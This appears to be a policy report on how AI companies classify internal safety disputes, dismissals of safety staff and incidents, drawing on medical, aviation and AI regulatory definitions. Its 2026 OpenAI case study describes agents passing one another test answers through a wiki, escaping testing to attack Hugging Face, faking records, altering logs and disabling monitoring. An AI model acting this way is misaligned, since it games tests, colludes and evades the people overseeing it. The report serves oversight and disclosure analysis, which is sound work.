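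OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had checked for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comments. He said the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he did not consider secret. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. She also said the company had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined.

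thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on Aschenbrenner's account, lists some of the company's other alleged complaints. He had talked to a think tank, and in a private message to a friend, about his view that AGI would probably become a government project. Aschenbrenner claimed that this was within OpenAI's norms and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed it. thezvi found the grounds so weak that they looked like the result of a fishing expedition, and had seen no denials.

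That conclusion is reasonable if the account is complete, but the account comes almost entirely from the man OpenAI dismissed. People outside the company have not seen the document, the warning or whatever else was in the file. It is also possible that OpenAI sincerely regarded the document as a leak but would not have dismissed him for it if he had not already annoyed the board's executives with a memo. In that case, the leak would be a real violation, but the memo would still be the reason he lost his job.

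### The executive who opposed adult mode

In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that the feature would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. The campaign group Demand Progress summarizes the report in its statement *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026).

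OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination, which she denied. The public does not know what she allegedly did, what evidence the company had, or whether anyone complained about her before she objected to the feature. Demand Progress, which was campaigning for state AI laws at the time, presented the dismissal as an example of AI companies ignoring safety warnings for profit, but its summary does not establish why OpenAI dismissed her.

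This is the easiest of the four cases to separate into a personnel question and a safety question. An investigator can find out whether an executive discriminated against a colleague without taking a position on sexual content in ChatGPT. The child-protection safeguards need checking whether or not the allegation is true, and product reviewers can test them without reading the executive's personnel file.

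### Timnit Gebru and the paper at Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The paper covered the models' environmental impact and tendency to reproduce biases in their training data. Managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if the company would not meet her conditions. She also criticized Google's treatment of women and minority staff in an email to an internal group.

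Google replied that it was accepting Gebru's resignation immediately, and called parts of her email inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper had ignored relevant research and that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of two weeks. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had dismissed her for criticism it didn't want to hear. Colleagues defended her, arguing that short notice was common and that Google did not normally review papers in this way.

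Whether Gebru resigned is disputed. She had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the date and gave her no chance to reconsider. The dispute matters less than it may seem, because if Google wanted her to leave over the paper, calling her departure a resignation would not change that.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the distrust her departure had caused and promised to review the circumstances. Google finished the review in February 2021 and announced changes to how it handled some departures, but did not publish its findings. An academic conference accepted the paper after its own review, and it was presented there in March 2021. This weakens the argument that the paper was too poor to publish, though a paper can pass peer review and still leave out research that Google's managers thought it should mention.

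### Signs that help tell the two apart

An observer can use four signs to judge such a dispute. Each is useful only to the extent that it appears more often in retaliatory dismissals than in dismissals honestly made for misconduct.

| Dismissal | Timing | Treatment of similar conduct | Who investigated | Separate examination of the concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | About a month after METR's report on Hugging Face | They say their conduct was normal; OpenAI has published no comparison | OpenAI | Not known; OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations |
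| Aschenbrenner | Some months after the memo | He says others shared such documents | OpenAI | OpenAI says it had already dealt with the security incident |
| The adult mode executive | After her warnings; exact sequence not public | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Gebru | Within days of challenging the decision on her paper | Colleagues say short notice was common | Google reviewed the departure afterwards | Conference reviewers accepted the paper |

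Timing is the sign of retaliation people notice first, but it is often weak evidence in cases involving safety staff, because raising concerns is part of their job. If a researcher raises one every month, any dismissal will come within a month of a concern, even if the reason is theft. Timing is stronger evidence when the company had long known about the alleged misconduct and acted only after the warning. It is fairly strong in Gebru's case, because Google objected to an email she had sent during the dispute.

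How the company treated other people for the same conduct is usually more informative. OpenAI could check how many employees kept access to an executive's inbox after they stopped needing it, and what happened to them. It could do the same for staff who used disappearing messages with outside researchers. But equal punishment doesn't rule out retaliation if the company looked for violations unequally. A manager who searches only the phones of people who have caused trouble will find violations only among them, and could then truthfully say that everyone caught received the same penalty. It would therefore help to know how many phones OpenAI checked and how it chose them.

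It also matters who investigated and whether the accused could reply. In all four cases, as far as outsiders know, the employer controlled any inquiry that took place. This is normal for a personnel matter and doesn't imply the findings were wrong, but it becomes a problem when the investigator reports to someone the warning embarrassed. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, but his account doesn't establish who conducted the inquiry or made the decision.

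If a company examined an employee's concern separately from the dismissal, observers have less reason to suspect that it dismissed the employee to bury the concern. Neglect of the concern supports the opposite conclusion less strongly. It may just be a sign of bad management, since companies also neglect plenty of warnings from people they never dismiss.

On these signs, Gebru's case looks the most like retaliation, mainly because the dispute over the paper led directly to her departure. Aschenbrenner's would look similar if an independent person confirmed his account. The adult mode case has too little public evidence to judge. For the three researchers, OpenAI's failure to put its reasons in writing counts against the company, but the reported phone evidence could turn out to be serious, and the conclusion may be different for Wang than for the other two.

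### What would show how often this happens

These cases became public because the people involved were well known, spoke out or attracted a reporter, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI companies mislabel retaliatory dismissals as misconduct cases, or how often former employees mislabel dismissals for misconduct as retaliation. They leave out employees who signed a settlement and stayed quiet, employees whose managers thanked them for a warning, and employees who leaked a secret and admitted it.

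Even a complete list of dismissals would have to be compared with the dismissal rate among employees who raised no concern. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees raise a safety concern in a year, and that the company dismisses 1 percent of the other 900. If it dismissed both groups at the same rate, it would dismiss an average of one of the 100 per year, and two or more in about one year out of four. Two dismissals could therefore easily be due to chance, even if they looked alarming in the newspapers. A company could also retaliate through poor reviews and dull assignments, which its dismissal figures would not show.

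To estimate the rate, someone would need these records:

- the date and content of each safety concern, informal ones included, and what the company did about it
- the date on which each conduct case began, and what prompted it
- the rule as it stood at the time, with the evidence that the employee broke it
- the penalties for other people who did the same thing
- the names of those who investigated and decided, with any stake they had in the concern
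- later appeals, settlements and court findings

An outside reviewer could then take a random sample of conduct files, remove every mention of safety concerns and ask experienced investigators what penalty each case deserved. If the company's penalties for people who had raised concerns were consistently harsher than the investigators' penalties, that would be good evidence of mislabelling. The method would work for an allegation like the one against the adult mode executive, but not for Korbak's case, because his file would make no sense without the conversations with METR.

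## Which categories make incident reporting work

A company can keep records of that kind only if its reporting system has a category for them. The people who design these categories (the incident taxonomy) therefore decide much of what anyone can examine later.

For *Defining and classifying medical error* (2004), Tamuz, Thomas and Franchois conducted 86 interviews at a teaching hospital, 36 of them in its pharmacy, about how staff monitored the safety of medicines. They found that the definition of an event could lead staff to report too little, and that the category for a medication error could change whether people thought reporting it would help or hurt them. Categories could also make later analysis easier or harder. Routines that helped the pharmacy learn from errors could reduce the flow of error data to the rest of the hospital.

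A pharmacist might notice that a doctor has prescribed ten times the right dose and get it corrected before the patient receives it. A hospital that counts only errors that reach patients would have nothing to report. The pharmacy may still log the correction and learn from it, but the people who train the doctors never hear about it. Similarly, if an AI test team fixed a problem and recorded it only in its own notes, the rest of the company would not hear about it. Tamuz and her colleagues studied a single hospital, so their interviews show how definitions can hide errors but not how often they do.

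### Sorting by harm or by cause

Harm is easier to record because staff can usually see whether anyone got hurt, and it helps managers decide what to deal with first. But the same fault can kill someone one week and hurt no one the next, and a system that sorts only by harm will separate the two events. GM's engineers classified the Cobalt's stalls as an inconvenience because they judged them by the harm they expected.

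Sorting reports by cause keeps events with similar causes together, even when the harm differs. *Investigating the incidence, nature, severity and potential causality of medication errors* covers 5,103 reports from a large public healthcare organization in Qatar. Two researchers independently sorted the errors into mistakes by staff (such as forgetting a dose), conditions that provoke mistakes, and weaknesses in the organization (such as a lack of resources). They also took each error's severity from the reports, so they could classify errors by both cause and harm.

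It probably helps to have an analyst, rather than the person reporting, identify the cause. If the researcher in the invented case had to state the cause on a form, they might write that the manager cared more about the launch date than about safety. The manager would call it scheduling, but both would agree that a test planned for ten days took three. A form limited to what happened can record that without an accusation, and an analyst who files it under "test shortened before release" will find it again when another manager does the same thing.

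### Near misses and the pilots' reporting system

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. The shortened test is a hazard. If the company released the model and an attacker got past its safeguards, but the company caught the attacker through monitoring before any damage occurred, that would be a near miss.

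*The role of information in reducing medical error* argues that doctors can learn different things from different kinds of mishap. A near miss can prompt them to re-examine their procedures, while the most serious events can show how something got past the hospital's protections. A hospital that accepts only reports of harm has to wait until a patient is hurt before it learns anything.

In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly escaped an accident. United warned its own pilots, but the American aviation industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA airliner descended too early on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

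The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it. NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in confidential reports, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. People file roughly 100,000 reports a year, mostly about events that hurt nobody.

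The waiver gives a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude a reason to report it, even if nobody else noticed. It would do less for the researcher, who wants to report someone else's deliberate decision. The manager might want a waiver but wouldn't qualify for it. Confidentiality would also be harder to preserve. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but everyone at the company would know which handful of people had run the test. A reporting system shared by several AI companies might help, provided its published findings left out details that identified the model.

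Even a good voluntary reporting system can't measure how often things go wrong. *Medication incidents in primary care medicine* describes a Swiss study in which doctors who had agreed to report medication errors left out about one in three they detected. They also reported more at the start than later, perhaps because they lost interest or forgot. If an AI company's staff report twice as many near misses this year, its models may have become more dangerous, or the staff may have started to trust the reporting system.

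### One label or several

NASA's analysts can attach several contributing factors to a report and then pick one as the primary problem. Someone worried about fatigue can therefore find every report in which it played a part, even when the main problem was something else. The guardians who hear staff concerns in England's health service also record several elements for one case.

Allowing more than one category per report makes the totals harder to read, but that is a minor drawback. If the company's form allowed only one, someone would have to file the researcher's email under either the missing days or the manager's interruptions, and anyone who later searched for the other subject would miss the email. Managers who want a single category for a summary can use a separate field for the primary problem.

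### Who assigns the label, and who can change it

The person who reports an event knows what they saw but may exaggerate its importance. Their company knows more about its systems, though it may prefer a milder label. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how OpenAI complies with laws on advanced AI, leaves the company to decide what counts as a safety incident. It lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI may detect a possible incident, along with automated monitoring, user feedback, regulators and the press. Staff then follow an internal response plan to assess whether the event qualifies and how severe it is, and OpenAI analyses whether the law requires it to notify anyone outside the company.

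Containing a problem before working out its legal category is sensible, but it means OpenAI sorts an employee's concern twice before a regulator might hear of it. OpenAI's description of this process includes no way for the employee to contest either decision.

Labels also need to change as people learn more. Under California's SB 53, a developer that reports an incident must explain why it qualifies, and can amend the report if it later learns more. The law does not require developers to record why an event did not qualify. A company can therefore dismiss an event with little or no explanation, and later reviewers may not know which assumption to check when a similar event occurs.

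Companies could fix this with little effort by keeping the reporter's original label next to every later one, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever changed it. This history would also help them notice gradual changes in how they classify a problem. NASA moved foam loss from "anomaly" to "turnaround issue" over several years, and each step looked small to the people who took it.

### Could an internal dispute be an AI incident?

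The AI incident definitions that matter most here come from SB 53, the EU AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a "serious incident". The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, defines AI incidents and AI hazards separately. Its definitions are not law, but it uses them in a public monitor that collects news reports about AI.

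| Definition | What has to happen | Is actual harm necessary? | Could an internal dispute fall within it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incident | One of four listed events involving an advanced model | Yes for three; the fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | No, but it could lead the company to discover one |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | An incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes, or a breach of those obligations | No, for the same reason |
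| OECD, AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including violations of rights | Yes | Only if the decision in dispute contributed to harm |
| OECD, AI hazard | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm | No | Yes, if the decision in dispute could plausibly lead to harm |

Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, the theft of a model's weights that injures nobody is not by itself an incident the developer must report to the state. The developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

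Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so an employee outside the safety team could in principle use that channel. The Office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update several definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers, but it need not do so for the definition of a critical safety incident.

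The shortened test doesn't meet the Californian or European definition, because no model has done anything yet. It could be an OECD hazard, since testing is part of developing a model and weak safeguards could plausibly let someone do harm. That classification depends on the decision to shorten the test, not on the dispute between the manager and the researcher, so it would be the same if the whole team had agreed.

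### How the OECD's monitor labelled a reorganization

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the OECD's monitor logged a report that OpenAI had broken up the team, under the heading *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*. The monitor labelled the entry an "AI Hazard".

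In the entry's explanation, an AI system wrote that removing dedicated oversight of catastrophic risks plausibly increases the chance of future harm to health, security or communities. Nobody had reported any harm yet, which ruled out "AI Incident". The system also rejected "complementary information", a category for background news, because it judged the reduction in oversight significant enough to lead to harm. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official views.

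The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim, then added the company's reply on 18 August. A spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether this means the Preparedness team no longer exists.

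The hazard label therefore depends on a disputed fact and an uncertain prediction. If OpenAI's description is right, several people still oversee these risks, so the monitor's stated reason is at least overstated. The Next Web described a different danger, that no single team now had the whole picture. It also gave the best opposing argument, that a central team can end up filing warnings without acting on them, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may get more done. OpenAI could still slow development over a risk after the reported break-up. It did so in early August, when its next model's ability to attack computer systems had reached a critical threshold.

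"Hazard" is a defensible label for the event as the newspapers first reported it. But "could plausibly lead to harm" is so broad that it covers almost any change to a safety team, including one that turned out to make the company safer. The monitor would be more useful if each entry showed whether the organization involved disputed the facts.

The entry's categories also don't match its explanation. The explanation is about harm to health, security and communities, including from biological weapons, but the entry lists the types of harm as reputational and economic, and the affected party as business. Someone who searched the monitor by type of harm for threats to public health could miss it.

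The reorganization would not be an incident under SB 53 or the EU AI Act, but California might still require OpenAI to disclose something about it. A large developer that materially modifies its published safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI's framework had named the team as the body responsible for a decision, replacing that team might well count as a material modification. For changes in who is responsible for safety, this rule is a better trigger for disclosure than an incident definition, because nobody has to predict harm.

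### Two incidents in one summer

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the clearest example of how a category can affect disclosure. In May and June, its AI agents were supposed to be completing test tasks but used a dormant German wiki to pass one another answers. In July, other agents being tested broke into Hugging Face's servers. The dates below come mostly from SiliconANGLE, a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, and Representative Greg Casar's follow-up letter to OpenAI.

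| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents first write to the wiki | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Agents first breach the boundary between OpenAI's systems and the internet | Unclear |
| 2 June | A moderator cleans up the wiki | The moderator, who saw only spam |
| 21 June | Someone on OpenAI's network browses the wiki; the edits stop the next day, apart from a brief burst in July | At least one person at OpenAI, probably |
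| 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity, and the tests continue | Whoever received the alerts |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the attack | The public |
| 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters describe the wiki incident | The public |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms it | The public |

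OpenAI took two days to announce the attack on Hugging Face and 76 days, counting from the visit on 21 June, to acknowledge the wiki incident. By its own account, it had categorized the attack as a security incident, which had an established response process, and the wiki incident as research, because it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and normally described it in research publications.

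The category probably explains part of the difference. But Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and, according to California, was the one that told OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet for long. The wiki's moderator did not know who was behind the spam. The attack was also much more serious than the spam, so a careful company might have announced it first even if both incidents had been in the same category.

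OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki incident. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), *Fortune* relays a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial, as Nolan reports it, doesn't address the claim about executives. If the employees are right, OpenAI had an internal dispute that summer about whether a misalignment finding was also an incident, and the people who thought it was had no agreed standard to cite.

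According to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026), two outside researchers came across the edits by searching the open web, without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI then conceded the point about standards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes it as saying it was "past time" to decide when and how to share misalignment incidents, and not just the "misalignment properties" of its models. The distinction is useful because a research paper can accurately report that a model sometimes cheats on tests without mentioning that a stranger had to clean up after the model on a particular day in June.

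On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting model misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). It was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Nolan reported that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organizations to misaligned activity by its agents. That report came in the same week that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public.

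OpenAI's old practice had a reasonable basis, because models misbehave constantly in training and announcing every case would bury the important ones. But OpenAI could have used a simple threshold for announcing a case, such as whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company. The wiki incident would have met that threshold on 2 June, when the moderator started deleting pages.

### What the law required OpenAI to disclose

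Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. That seems right for the wiki incident, since nobody was hurt and it would be hard to show that agents swapping test answers had materially raised catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. Casar wrote that investigators had found agents faking records and trying to alter logs to avoid detection, which resembles the fourth kind of critical safety incident. It would qualify only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the developer is the first to judge whether it meets those conditions.

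A later discovery may fit better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because those agents were doing internal work, the exception for tests might not apply. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027.

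European rules were only a little clearer. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026), The Next Web judged that the wiki incident didn't fit cleanly into either category. OpenAI still sent the European Commission an incident report. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report arrived, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI told regulators before the story broke.

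### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. Bonta also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky.

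The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning it thinks they are true but has yet to prove them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour since the attack, including by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating its reporting framework. He added that OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

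The dispute is partly about what OpenAI should have to count. According to the complaint, the company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state says it instead received material including blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

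OpenAI published six reports in September and had alerted more than 100 organizations by October. One report could cover several losses of control, some losses of control may never have affected anyone outside the company, and a single incident could affect dozens of organizations. Subtracting six from 80 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI hid 74 incidents. Outsiders can't compare these three figures, even though they all come from the same company. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) argued for a common reporting format in healthcare because people could not compare the causes of harm across different systems without a common language.

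The state's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still come into the case. But Bonta could sue without first establishing that anything met the definition of a critical safety incident. A company that uses a high reporting threshold to decide what to disclose may still have to explain in court why it did not disclose more.

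### Do two reviewers choose the same label?

A clear written definition is not much use if the people applying it disagree. Suppose two reviewers at an AI company separately sort the same 100 disputes into safety matters and everything else. Each marks 20 as safety matters, ten of them in common. They agree on those ten and on the 70 that neither marked, which is 80 percent of the disputes.

That sounds good, but they would agree on most disputes by chance. If each reviewer picked 20 at random, the probability that both marked a particular dispute as safety would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The probability that neither did would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. On average they would agree on 68 percent of the disputes without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that there could have been:

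κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here, a kappa of 0.375 means that when one reviewer calls an employee's complaint a safety matter, there is an even chance that the other will disagree. The simple percentage of agreement is even more misleading when safety disputes are rare. If each reviewer marked only two of the 100 disputes as safety matters, and only one dispute was marked by both, they would agree on 98 percent of all the disputes but on only one of the three that either had marked.

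Real taxonomies can produce higher agreement. Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider (2007), in *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*, asked 101 people who worked with an American error-reporting system to sort 27 written scenarios. The scheme has nine categories, from circumstances that could cause an error to an error that contributes to a death, so it covers hazards and near misses as well as harm. Agreement (kappa) was 0.61. Merging the nine categories into six raised it to 0.74.

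Merging categories is an easy way to improve agreement, but it discards distinctions that someone may need. The figures may also overstate how consistently people would apply the scheme in practice, because a written scenario gives everyone the same facts. Reviewers of a real dispute would have to decide whom to believe, and "safety matter" is a vaguer category than "the error reached the patient". No AI company has published a comparable figure for its own internal disputes.

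A company could test its categories in a few days by having two people from different departments classify the same 100 old complaints, with names and outcomes removed, without conferring. Their disagreements would show which definitions needed rewriting, and a second test on fresh complaints would show whether the rewriting had worked.

High agreement would still not prove the labels were right. Rodney Rocha and several of his colleagues at NASA agreed that the foam strike on *Columbia* was not a safety-of-flight issue.

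## Criteria for classifying an internal dispute

Reviewers can agree on a label and still be wrong, so a company needs a way to limit the damage from mistakes. The seven steps below are this report's own synthesis. No company or regulator appears to use all of them together, but most have a precedent.

1. Set aside names and motives, and write down the claim that remains. The NRC, America's nuclear regulator, told the panels that heard its own staff's disagreements to disregard motives. In NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), which covers complaints about the companies it regulates, the agency also has staff remove the complainant's name from working documents where practical.
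2. Ask whether the claim concerns possible harm from a particular system, or whether a safeguard works or people followed it. OpenAI's current definition of an AI safety concern covers most of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) add a useful example, pressure to compromise safety standards.
3. Ask whether an identifiable safety decision relies on the disputed point. This is the dependence argument with the limit that stops it from covering everything. A yes here or at step 2 adds a safety label without removing any other label.
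4. Let likelihood, timing and severity set the urgency. These are the Federal Circuit's three factors, which Gilbert Employment Law's *MSPB Upholds Former Park Police Chief's Removal* quotes. The court used them to decide which disclosures the law protects, but here they decide only how soon someone must act.
5. Don't let anyone whose conduct or target is in dispute assign the label. The NRC generally won't ask a company to examine an allegation against its own senior managers.
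6. Before removing a safety label, require written reasons, a second signature and a route of appeal. NRC staff write up their reasons for closing a concern, and their branch chief must agree. The appeal comes from NASA's dissent process and from the one the NRC has since abolished.
7. Reopen the label when the facts change. The NRC's review board meets again if new information changes the safety significance of an allegation.

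Staff can easily add a safety label under these steps, but removing one takes work. The NRC accepts any concern that fits its definition of an allegation, an unproven assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in the activities it regulates. A board of at least three people then decides how much effort each allegation deserves. The board normally meets within 30 days, or sooner if the danger is urgent. Accepting an allegation therefore commits the agency to looking at it, but perhaps only briefly.

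In an emergency, the NRC makes an exception to its rule about accused managers and will normally contact the company even if the allegation is against them, because the people running a reactor can act faster than an inspector. An AI company could likewise ask the manager in the invented case to hold the launch or hand over the test plan, while someone else decides whether the dispute is a safety matter. In 2009 the watchdog group POGO objected to the NRC's policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to companies, because it thought the agency relied on them too much. The NRC's current rules still favour asking the company where appropriate, but require staff to verify parts of the answer.

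OpenAI has parts of steps 5 and 6. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report, but its policy mentions no such check for AI safety concerns. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company has promised to document relevant reports made to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. A concern that Compliance closes as a business decision may never reach that group, so the promise doesn't cover the most important removals.

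### What a wrong label costs

If a company reviews a harmless matter, it wastes the reviewers' time. If it fails to review a dangerous one, it may suffer a loss that a review would have avoided. Let C be the cost of the review, L the loss it would avoid if the problem is real, and p the chance that the problem is real. The company pays C every time but avoids L only when there is a problem, so on average the review is worth its cost when

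p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

Suppose three reviewers would each spend 20 hours, or 60 staff-hours in total, deciding whether a shortened test was enough. If a serious weakness went unnoticed, the company would spend 6,000 staff-hours withdrawing, repairing and retesting the model. The review is therefore worth the time if the chance of a serious weakness is above 1 percent (60 divided by 6,000).

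That threshold is low, but it doesn't justify a full review of every worry. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 worries each year are real. Reviewing them all would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time, and would prevent 60,000 hours of losses, so the company would only break even.

Suppose someone first spends an hour screening each worry and is right 90 percent of the time, as the managers in that example were. They would send 108 worries to a full review. The screening and the reviews together would take 7,480 hours and avoid 54,000, though the screening would miss one real danger. Steps 2 and 3 therefore use questions that someone can answer quickly.

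The formula leaves out several things:

- The estimates are uncertain. If the loss could be anything from 600 to 60,000 hours, the threshold could be anything from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, and a manager who wants to launch has a reason to choose the smaller loss.
- Reviewers miss things. If they would catch only half of the serious weaknesses, the review avoids half as much loss on average, and the threshold doubles to 2 percent.
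- A company has a limited number of reviewers. If they have time for only one review, a 1 percent chance of losing 60,000 hours should come before a 2 percent chance of losing 6,000, even though it is less likely to be real.
- The company pays for the review, but people outside it may suffer much of the harm. A company that counts only its own staff-hours will set the threshold too high, and nobody can sensibly convert deaths into staff-hours.

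### The shortened test, step by step

Removing names and motives from the researcher's email leaves two claims. The first is that the company did three of its ten planned days of testing, which left out the slower attempts to get around the safeguards. The second is that a manager interrupts a researcher in meetings. The researcher should approve this wording, because the manager could say just as truthfully that the standard test took place. The NRC similarly restates a complainant's concerns in its acknowledgment letter.

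The claim about testing gets a safety label at step 2, because it concerns whether a safeguard works. It would also get one at step 3, since the decision to launch relies on it. It keeps a commercial label too, because the launch date is partly a business decision.

The claim about interruptions is classified as only personal, unless the manager also talks over other people who report faults. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats concerns about employees' ability to raise safety issues as allegations, and an AI company should do the same, because it loses a safeguard when testers can't speak up.

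At step 4, the likelihood of a serious weakness is unknown, because the missing days were meant to reveal it. But the harm could be severe and the launch is close, so someone should review the test plan that day. If the launch were three months away, the claim would get the same label, but the review could wait a week or two.

A compliance officer outside the launch team should decide whether the dispute is a safety matter, with help from a tester on another team who can explain what the missing days were for. The researcher can propose a classification but can't make the decision, and neither can the manager or an executive who moved the launch date.

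Suppose the compliance officer wants to remove the safety label and call the matter scheduling. An adequate written reason would be that another team had already tried the same attacks on the same model. The manager's authority to shorten the test wouldn't be enough, because the researcher disputes whether the test was long enough. A member of the safety review body would also have to sign, and the researcher could appeal to the board's safety committee. The label should stay on until the appeal ends, and the appeal has to end before the launch to be of any use.

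If the manager restores the seven days, the compliance officer can record the change and close the safety part of the dispute that same afternoon. If the company launches on the earlier date and someone outside the company later publishes a way around the safeguards, the compliance officer should reopen the case, even if everyone signed the original decision in good faith.

The label doesn't stop the launch by itself. The reviewers could decide that three days were enough, or senior leaders could accept the risk, but either decision would have to be made in writing after someone able to judge the test had looked at it.

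### Four other disputes

| Dispute | Claim that remains | Harm or safeguard? | Safety decision that relies on it | Labels | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester complains about pay | Two people earn different amounts for the same work | No | None | Personal | Ordinary |
| Sales staff want a cheaper subscription and finance staff object | A lower price would bring in more revenue | No | None | Commercial | Ordinary |
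| The GPT-4 Turbo review | OpenAI's lawyers said the model didn't need the review | Yes, whether people followed a safeguard | Releasing the model without the review | Safety and personal | High until the model had its review |
| The *Columbia* foam strike | Foam hit the wing, and nobody knows how much damage it did | Yes, possible harm | Bringing the shuttle home without inspecting the wing | Safety, as well as maintenance | Very high, with a crew in orbit |

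The first two disputes could also count as safety matters if the facts were slightly different. If testers earn a bonus for finishing before the launch date, a complaint about their pay also concerns whether the testing works. If the cheaper subscription drops an identity check that keeps banned users out, the pricing dispute also concerns a safeguard.

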